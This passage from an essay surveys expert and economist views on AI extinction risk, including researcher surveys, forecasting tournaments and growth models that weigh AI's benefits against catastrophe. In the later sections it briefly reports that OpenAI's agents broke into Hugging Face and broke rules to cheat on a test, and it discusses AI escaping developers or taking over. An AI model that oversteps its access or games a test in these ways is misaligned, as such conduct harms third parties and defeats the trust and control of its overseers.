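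Researchers' views on particular tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had forecast in 2016, 15 moved later. Researchers now expected to reach the final goal sooner, even though they expected many of the steps towards it to take longer.

The median risk could stay at 5% partly because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist "at some point", which fixes the first of the three factors, arrival, at 100%. A researcher who moved their forecast for its arrival from 2060 to 2047, but still thought the machines equally hard to control, would give the same answer as before.

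The median can also hide changes on either side of it, since 5% is a convenient round number for a risk that seems small but not negligible. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. By these measures, researchers as a group became slightly less worried during the year when Hinton and Bengio publicly warned about AI. Part of the fall may come from a difference in who finished the surveys, because 27% of participants abandoned the 2022 survey and only 5% abandoned the 2023 one.

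For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to consider futures with slow and rapid AI progress. Their answers imply that an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity is five times as likely in the rapid future as in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller accidents would prompt protective laws before anything that deadly happened.

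The median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys did not rise when the expected arrival of the machines moved 13 years earlier, possibly because it still seemed decades away. Losing 13 years matters less to someone who expects to have 24 left than to someone who expects to have 15.

Forecasts have probably moved earlier again since then. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summed up the results in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI was 2039 in 2023 and had moved to 2031 by 2025.

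### What researchers say worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk chose the survey questions. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a public repository, and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities.

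The survey's 3,718 written answers were sorted by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

Extinction's rank depends partly on how the coders grouped the answers. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, the problem that most people who fear extinction are trying to solve. If the coders had combined the two categories, the total would have been up to 7%, still a minority but about as many as wrote about jobs.

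O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but this goes beyond what the answers show. A person can worry most about fraud and still expect superintelligence, and 51% of respondents in the same survey thought AGI was inevitable (Tech Brew, 2025). These respondents were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when they realised AI was arriving sooner than they had expected, but many of their colleagues evidently expect it to arrive and look forward to it.

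The team's own summary, RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers are valuable as a picture of what researchers currently think, not for their predictive power. The 3% figure therefore can't show that the risk is small.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The same researcher can count as worried in one survey and unworried in another because the surveys ask different questions. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction one day and is almost certain to fill the next election with fake videos. This person would be in the worried half of the AI Impacts survey, which asks for a probability, but might be in the unworried 97% of the London team's survey, which asks for the greatest worry, by answering "fake videos".

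The AI Impacts results suggest that many researchers think this way. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. The scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its developers set its goals wrongly ranked seventh by the share who called for extreme concern.

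Wording also shifted the results of other surveys in different directions. Grace and colleagues describe two of these surveys, one of computational linguists and one of computer science professors. Field asked 111 experts, most of them recruited through a leading machine learning conference, whether they agreed or disagreed with a set of statements.

| Respondents | What the organisers asked | Result |
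|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | Probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 47% gave at least 10% |
| 327 computational linguists (2022) | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| 216 computer science professors (2023) | How optimistic they were about where AI will end up | 72% were optimistic |
| 111 AI experts (2025) | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | More than three-quarters agreed |
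| 3,718 AI researchers (2024) | The one thing about AI that worried them most | 3% named existential risk |

One person could be in the majority in every row except the second without contradiction, and someone who gave extinction a 10% chance could easily be an optimist. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public, according to O'Donovan and colleagues.

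In August and September 2025, a team interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about AI systems that do AI research. Twenty of them counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the company researchers were. Company researchers see newer systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, and either could help explain the difference. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't represent the field, and the interviewers raised the subject themselves.

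The form of the questions doesn't fully explain the difference between these answers. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people equals 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. If half the researchers meant their estimates literally, more than 3% would surely have named extinction as their greatest worry. Some may worry more about things that are close and certain. Others probably wrote 10% because a form asked for a number, and don't believe it the way they believe their own job is at risk.

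### Superforecasters, specialists and the effect of debate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) would agree about threats to humanity if they argued for long enough. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

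| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
| AI specialists | 3% |
| General specialists in existential risk | 4.75% |

The superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of the AI specialists'. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams, but the gap hardly narrowed.

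Each group could reasonably distrust the other. Many existential risk specialists chose their career because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on questions that are settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions. A habit that works well on ordinary questions, such as assuming that things will go on much as before, might fail badly on this one.

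An event at Harvard in March 2026 offers a comparison with the tournament. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. A Harvard physicist then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience almost the same extinction question as AI Impacts. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had heard only a little about the arguments beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

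Newcomers' estimates moved a long way in an hour, even though months of debate barely changed those of people who already knew the arguments. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the event's one main speaker. The starting median of 50% also shows how much the answers depend on who attends, though Kestin and Soares's added instruction to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" probably raised them too.

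In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new estimates of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If the superforecasters of 2022 had a similar view of timing, their low estimate of the risk must have come from greater confidence that people would keep control of such AI, or that humanity would survive losing control, not from doubts that it would arrive.

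### Whether researchers want to slow down

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a rival racing ahead. Even with that worry removed, researchers were evenly split, with 35% choosing slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed. In the London survey a year later, about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew.

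By November 2026, the balance of opinion among AI researchers seems to have shifted. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The report came a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

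The rise from 35% to over half is suggestive, but it may not reflect a change of mind, since different people answered differently worded questions. The majority for "slowing or stopping" would also include both someone who wants an extra month of testing before each release and someone who wants a permanent worldwide ban. In 2022, nearly half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so the unease that Sandle describes as "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners" had spread beyond that group by then.

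The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, began surveying national security practitioners at the end of April 2026. IST reports that nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Department of Defense and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which IST published, reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the highest level they would accept for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

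The 61% are the officials who put the risk above the level they would tolerate, even if they thought it was low. An official who would tolerate a 1% risk and thinks it is 2% is included, while one who would tolerate 20% and thinks it is 15% is not. Still, many people whose careers were about keeping America ahead thought the risk might already be too high. They answered before that summer's loss-of-control incidents, which the report's lead author expected would have influenced the results.

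The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. In late 2025, another group of experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds. They gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with the risks but expected users and the public to suffer most of the harm (MIT Sloan), which is similar to economists' concern about harm to third parties.

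### Who did not answer

A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) raised an obvious doubt about these results. Researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have bothered to open the survey, and they would have answered differently.

The low response rate could have a large effect on these results. In 2023, 85% of the people invited to the survey did not take part. Of those who answered the general extinction question, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. If the missing researchers were only half as likely to give such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be roughly 27%. If they all thought the risk was zero, it would be roughly 7%.

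The survey by Grace and colleagues is very unlikely to have attracted only enthusiasts. They paid people to take part and said little about the subject beforehand. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. But researchers with the same job and seniority can still differ in how worried they are, and Grace and colleagues couldn't compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never replied.

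The same doubt applies even more to the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes people who started the survey and did not finish. They analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited. They offered no payment, and people who dislike talk of extinction may have taken part in order to say so.

Some researchers refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Hubert Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire for much the same reason a decade earlier. If sceptics refuse to answer surveys they consider alarmist, the results will overstate the profession's concern.

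The wording can matter even more when people have no settled view. In the 2022 tournament study, the organisers also asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. The graduates' answers were almost a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, and their answers would probably change much less, but nobody has run the same test on them. Kauk also asked the 241 language models to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list of four, and 88% of the answers were loss of control.

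### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Like other technologists, AI researchers are better placed to judge what AI systems can do than how companies, governments and societies will react to them. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. That may be true of the public, but it doesn't explain the concerns of Bengio and Russell, who understand the research well.

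AI researchers are not reliable forecasters even of their own field. In 2023, their forecasts for when AI could do every task and when it could do every occupation were still almost 70 years apart. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing, researchers put it 17 years away. When they were given specific years and asked for the probability by each, their answers implied 34 years. A government deciding how soon to prepare could use the same survey to justify two quite different plans.

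Mathematics has provided the clearest test so far. In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, one quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A single surprise doesn't prove that 30% was a bad estimate, but Kestin and Soares report that AI also became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

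These errors all made AI seem further away than it was, but researchers have also erred in the other direction. In 2016 they gave earlier dates for machines replacing truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants than they gave in 2022 and 2023. They may have underestimated how soon AI would do work that a computer can check for itself, and overestimated how soon it would do physical work. Their forecast dates should therefore be read with wide margins of error. Nobody can yet check their estimates of extinction risk in the same way.

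## 2023 to 2026: economic models that weigh growth against extinction

Survey organisers had asked researchers how likely extinction was, but not how large a risk AI's benefits would justify. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used ordinary economic tools to analyse that trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*). In his simplest model, society has an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. People choose how many years to run the AI, then switch it off and keep the income they have reached.

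### What a year of life is worth

Jones needed to put a dollar value on life to weigh income against survival. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually. A year of life is worth more than a year's spending because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, matter far more to people than the last few thousand.

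Jones measured how well off people are with a standard formula:

well-being = b + consumption^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Consumption is measured relative to today's average, which is set to 1, and death has a well-being of zero. As in the interest-rate rule, γ is curvature. At curvature 2, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much. When γ is 1, the formula becomes b + ln(consumption), which economists call logarithmic utility. The constant b makes living better than dying. For a year of life to be worth six years' consumption, people today must have a well-being of 6, so b has to be 6 at curvature 1 and 7 at curvature 2.

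### A gamble on ten times the income

Suppose an AI will either kill everyone at once or multiply everyone's consumption by ten for good. The formula gives these values:

| Consumption, compared with today | Well-being at curvature 1 | Well-being at curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

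The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the new well-being is at least 6. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 6/(6 + ln 10), or about 28%. With curvature 2 it is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%.

At curvature 2, making the AI more productive hardly changes the acceptable risk. Utility is 6 at today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times that, and it can't exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk only to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. In slides from 2025, Jones explained the intuition by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have.

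### How long to run the AI

In Jones's own version, people decide each year whether to keep using AI. Another year of use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10% divided by 1%). A year of life is worth six years' consumption at first, but its value rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop using AI.

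| Curvature | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so they should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three curvatures is right.

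Rich and poor people could reasonably disagree about whether the same AI is worth its risk. At curvature 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. That person would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse, because extra income still benefits them a lot.

### An AI that also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, people face the risk of extinction once, at the start, instead of every year, and consumption grows by 2% a year if they reject the AI. The model also covers the case where AI cures diseases, cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and so raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

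| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Each entry is the highest extinction risk worth accepting. At curvature 2, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, about half the 14% in the simple gamble, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway.

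Longer life raises the extinction risk people would accept far more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do. If an AI doubled everyone's lifespan and did nothing else, a 50% risk of extinction would leave the expected number of years unchanged. Jones's figures for acceptable risk are below 50% mainly because people in the model care less about distant years than about near ones.

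The high figures in the last column depend on the generous assumption that, without the AI, the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine or a less dangerous kind of AI would also halve it within a century, the gamble would only bring that gain sooner, and the acceptable risk would fall, just as ordinary growth lowered the 14% figure.

The second model also offers only two choices, now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of the model, adds the option to pause. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the extension showed that a pause is best under some assumptions.

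### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones next assumed that somebody will build the AI whatever economists advise. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asked how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the cost over that time at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

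Posner had multiplied a loss by its probability in much the same way in 2004. The new part is a model of what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline, the risk over the next decade is 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He concludes that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and then changes one assumption at a time:

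| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best level of spending to reduce the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was justified in about 65% of the runs, but in a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the money did too little to reduce it.

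These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and in the model it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost.

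Spending 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person and, under Jones's assumptions, remove about 7% of the risk that spending can remove. If the total risk over the decade is 1%, that lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth about $3,400 per person, less than the cost. If the total risk is 5%, the reduction is 0.17 points, worth about $17,000 per person. Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified therefore holds for someone who puts the risk near 5%, but probably not for someone who puts it at 1%. Neither calculation includes any benefit to people who haven't been born yet.

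### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly in order to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden flaw, and if the flaw appears, some industries will be unable to switch back. For example, schools that have rebuilt their teaching around chatbots might be unable to return to the old methods, even after learning that pupils do worse.

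Waiting is useful because it provides information. In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without trouble, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to start with the industries where a failure would do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows.

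A technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. In the example, where the old technology brings growth of 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it brings 2.6%, and almost 60 if it brings 3.8%. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because a delay of a few years loses only a small part of benefits that will keep growing for a very long time. The result holds only when the possible damage is large compared with what the technology produces. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

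Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could come first. A single tax on all industries would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that vary by industry, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most sensitive industries until it has a good record.

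Caution can also reduce innovation. Joshua Gans (2024) cites evidence that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability.

The model fits disinformation and job losses better than it fits extinction. In the model, the damage is lost output, which people survive and can learn from. Society also learns at the same speed in the model however little it uses the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. But if a flaw shows up only when millions of people use a system, slow adoption delays its discovery. Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that escapes from its developer, and neither does BCS's proposal to regulate only how people use AI.

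### Putting p(doom) into a growth model

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of disaster into four parts: that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives (p1), that it takes over the important decisions (p2), that its goals are wrong from the start (p3), and, if they are right at first, that people can't correct them when they later go wrong (p4). Their formula is:

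p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If each part is 50%, the total is about 19%. The second half of the formula covers the danger that an AI serves people well for decades before its goals stop fitting their needs. Jones's one-off risk leaves out this danger.

Someone who puts every part at 50% gets a p(doom) of about 20%. So does someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, gives it a 30% chance of taking over, and puts p3 at 30% and p4 at 50%. The second person should expect much more growth, so the same p(doom) may be worth accepting for only one of them.

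Growiec and Prettner then asked how much risk a government that cared equally about everyone would accept. They assumed growth of 30% a year after a takeover and discounted the future at 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, the government would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. With a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, it would accept no more than 0.28%. The government would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

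The 0.28% limit is much stricter than anything in Jones's tables, and curvature explains only part of the difference. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. With curvature of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones's figure of six years comes from the values that US agencies use. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, the highest acceptable risk is about 16%. The claim that almost no risk is tolerable therefore depends on a value of life that few governments would accept.

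Their estimate of the value of safety is less sensitive to this choice. With logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy that grows 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. A government that doesn't expect 30% growth would therefore have good reason to doubt the 87.5% estimate.

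### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), Li Gan models the risk as depending on what developers do with their time. A regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed roughly 1% in any month, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. "Catastrophe" here means a permanent loss of human control, which might or might not lead to extinction.

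Gan took the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, a company would need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats the top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. In Gan's model, the company can instead use all its computers for safety work for up to a year, then develop the same AI over the same 18 months.

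This works because the company's computing power quadruples every year. Full-speed development uses half of it. A year later, the same work needs only an eighth, so the company can keep using much of the rest for safety. Such a plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

The plan depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. By the end, the company has to cut the danger to about one fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be, which means halving it almost six times. On Gan's assumptions, each halving takes about three months of the company's entire computing power, so the full reduction would take some 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as that, the company could not keep both promises under any plan. Slowing down without doing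 safety research could even add to the danger, because the models already in use could still cause harm in the extra months.

### Where the probability comes from

Each of these models takes the probability of disaster, or the numbers that determine it, as an input. Jones called his yearly risks "completely made up", and doubling one of them changed the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to none. Someone as confident as LeCun and someone as worried as Yudkowsky could accept all the same equations and still give opposite advice, because they would enter different probabilities.

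The models are useful for identifying which disagreements matter. The median AI researcher in the surveys gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In Jones's model, at curvature 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings only wealth and 29% if it also doubles lifespans. For someone who accepts the 5% estimate, whether to take the risk depends largely on what AI would do for medicine, which doctors and biologists can investigate without settling whether machines will seek power.

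### People who are not yet born

Jones's spending model leaves out future generations by default, and including just one nearly doubled the optimal spending. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and curvature 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a longer and more valuable future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would live longer too. This again assumes that people will never live that long without the AI.

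Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk. Many people would disagree, because if only a tenth died, the survivors could rebuild and have children. Anyone who sees extinction as worse for this reason should accept less risk than Jones's tables allow.

### Who makes the decision

Jones's models assume that society can choose together. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, an online commentary, calls this "a big if". Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble. In his slides, Jones raised a similar possibility about entrepreneurs. If entrepreneurs act as though their utility has a curvature of 1, while the public's has a curvature of 2, they could sincerely favour a 30% risk of extinction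 that most people would reject.

Competition can lead to the same result even when everyone is equally cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would both suffer from a disaster. Suppose releasing an AI costs 10 and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each developer would lose 100. Someone who cared about both developers would release the AI only if success were worth at least 33. A developer who counted only its own losses would release it if success were worth 22, and fear of coming second could push it to release even sooner.

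*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader in AI development and a follower six months behind. If only the leader pauses, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months, though this figure depends heavily on how quickly the follower is assumed to catch up. The leader could pause for longer without losing its lead only if the follower stopped as well.

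## 2023 to 2026: economists who changed their minds and those who did not

Economists who use the growth models have to supply the probability of disaster themselves. Among six well-known economists who have written about AI for years, Noah Smith has announced the largest change of mind. He now thinks AI is much more likely to bring down civilization than he once did. Bryan Caplan and Daron Acemoglu announced narrower changes, Caplan about what AI can do and Acemoglu about how soon it will cause disruption.

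| Economist | Earlier view | Later statement | Declared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Language models can't destroy humanity (2023) | AI-assisted pandemics are the most pressing issue of all (December 2026) | More worried about people misusing AI |
| Caplan | Fear of extinction from AI is "fanciful" (2017) | A second bet against the end of the world (by June 2026) | About AI's abilities only (2023) |
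| Tyler Cowen | Nobody can foresee the outcome (2023) | Worried people should make predictions investors can use (September 2026) | None |
| Robin Hanson | No single AI will outgrow the rest of the world (2008) | Much the same (2023) | None |
| Acemoglu | AI will add little to productivity (2024) | AI must be redirected to help workers (July 2026) | More worried about near-term disruption |
| Anton Korinek | AGI might arrive in 5 or 20 years (2023) | Societies may have only a few years to adapt (July 2026) | None |

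### Noah Smith

Smith writes *Noahpinion*, a widely read economics newsletter. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) listed ways that humanity could die out quickly, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a program that only produces text to cause any of them. He argued that nobody would connect a chatbot to nuclear missiles, and that a terrorist who asked one for instructions would get only what a search engine could already find. If clever talk were enough to make people destroy themselves, he added, some cult or dictator would eventually manage it anyway. He allowed that AGI "might kill us", but doubted that language models had brought it any closer.

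In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published in early 2026, Smith explained what he had missed. Computer code is also a language, and in one way it is easier to learn than English, because a computer can check whether a program works. A model that writes and runs code can act on whatever computers control. Smith still thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023. His mistake was to assume that language models could only be used as chatbots.

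His greatest fear now is that somebody will use AI agents to create a pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19. This is misuse, so it falls outside the three factors of arrival, loss of control and extinction. He also worries that people will forget how to program. If AI writes all the software that runs farm machinery and that software fails, there may be nobody left who can repair it before food runs out. He ranks this lower because several companies make AI, and one company's system could probably fix what another's had broken.

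Smith told Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that AI would develop from a chatbot into a genie and then into a god. He used "genie" to mean an extremely capable AI that can work alone for a long time but still does whatever its owner asks. He had not expected AI to stay so obedient as it grew more powerful. He thinks a god would have little reason to kill people, but some of the people giving orders to a genie would want to use it to kill others.

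Smith worries mostly that AI will obey people who want to do harm, whereas Hinton and Bengio worry that it won't do what people want. He therefore finds some disobedience reassuring, because an AI that strays from its instructions might also fail to carry out a terrible one, and because a small accident would warn governments before a large one happened. He pointed out that US authorities began to watch for suspicious fertiliser purchases only after the Oklahoma City bombing.

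A few months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Smith's hope about warnings held up fairly well, since by September many politicians were calling for regulation, though he still wanted sceptics "properly scared" (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). His other hope looks weaker, because the agents broke the rules to cheat on a test, and that gives no reason to expect that a disobedient AI would refuse to do something terrible.

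The size of his change is hard to measure. In December 2025 Smith put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. In the 2026 interview he put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization at roughly 10%, and guessed that he would earlier have said about 1% for collapse. The tenfold rise in the headline depends on that guess. The 10% is a hundred times the 0.1%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 10% also includes collapse. When Shapira asked how much of the 10% was for permanent outcomes, Smith said he couldn't give a useful number.

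He also openly described how he reached 10%. He asked several chatbots for an estimate and argued with them until they moved from about 1.5% to 10%. He then noticed that many forecasts in a 2023 study clustered near zero or near 10%. The chatbots' answers add very little evidence, because he pushed them in only one direction. His explanation of what he had missed is much more informative than the 10% figure.

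Smith still considers a robot uprising highly unlikely in the near future, because AI needs people to mine metals, build chips and maintain data centres, and will for years. By the time it no longer needs them, he expects it to be intelligent enough to prefer peaceful coexistence, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This second argument conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It also generalises from humans, who gain a lot by cooperating with one another. A machine that could make everything it needed would gain much less by cooperating with us.

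On 4 December 2026, in the introduction to *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), Smith called the defence against AI-assisted pandemics the most pressing issue facing humanity. Some biologists think he exaggerates. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes the computational biologist Claus Wilke, who pointed out that he, unlike Smith, had worked on such designs.

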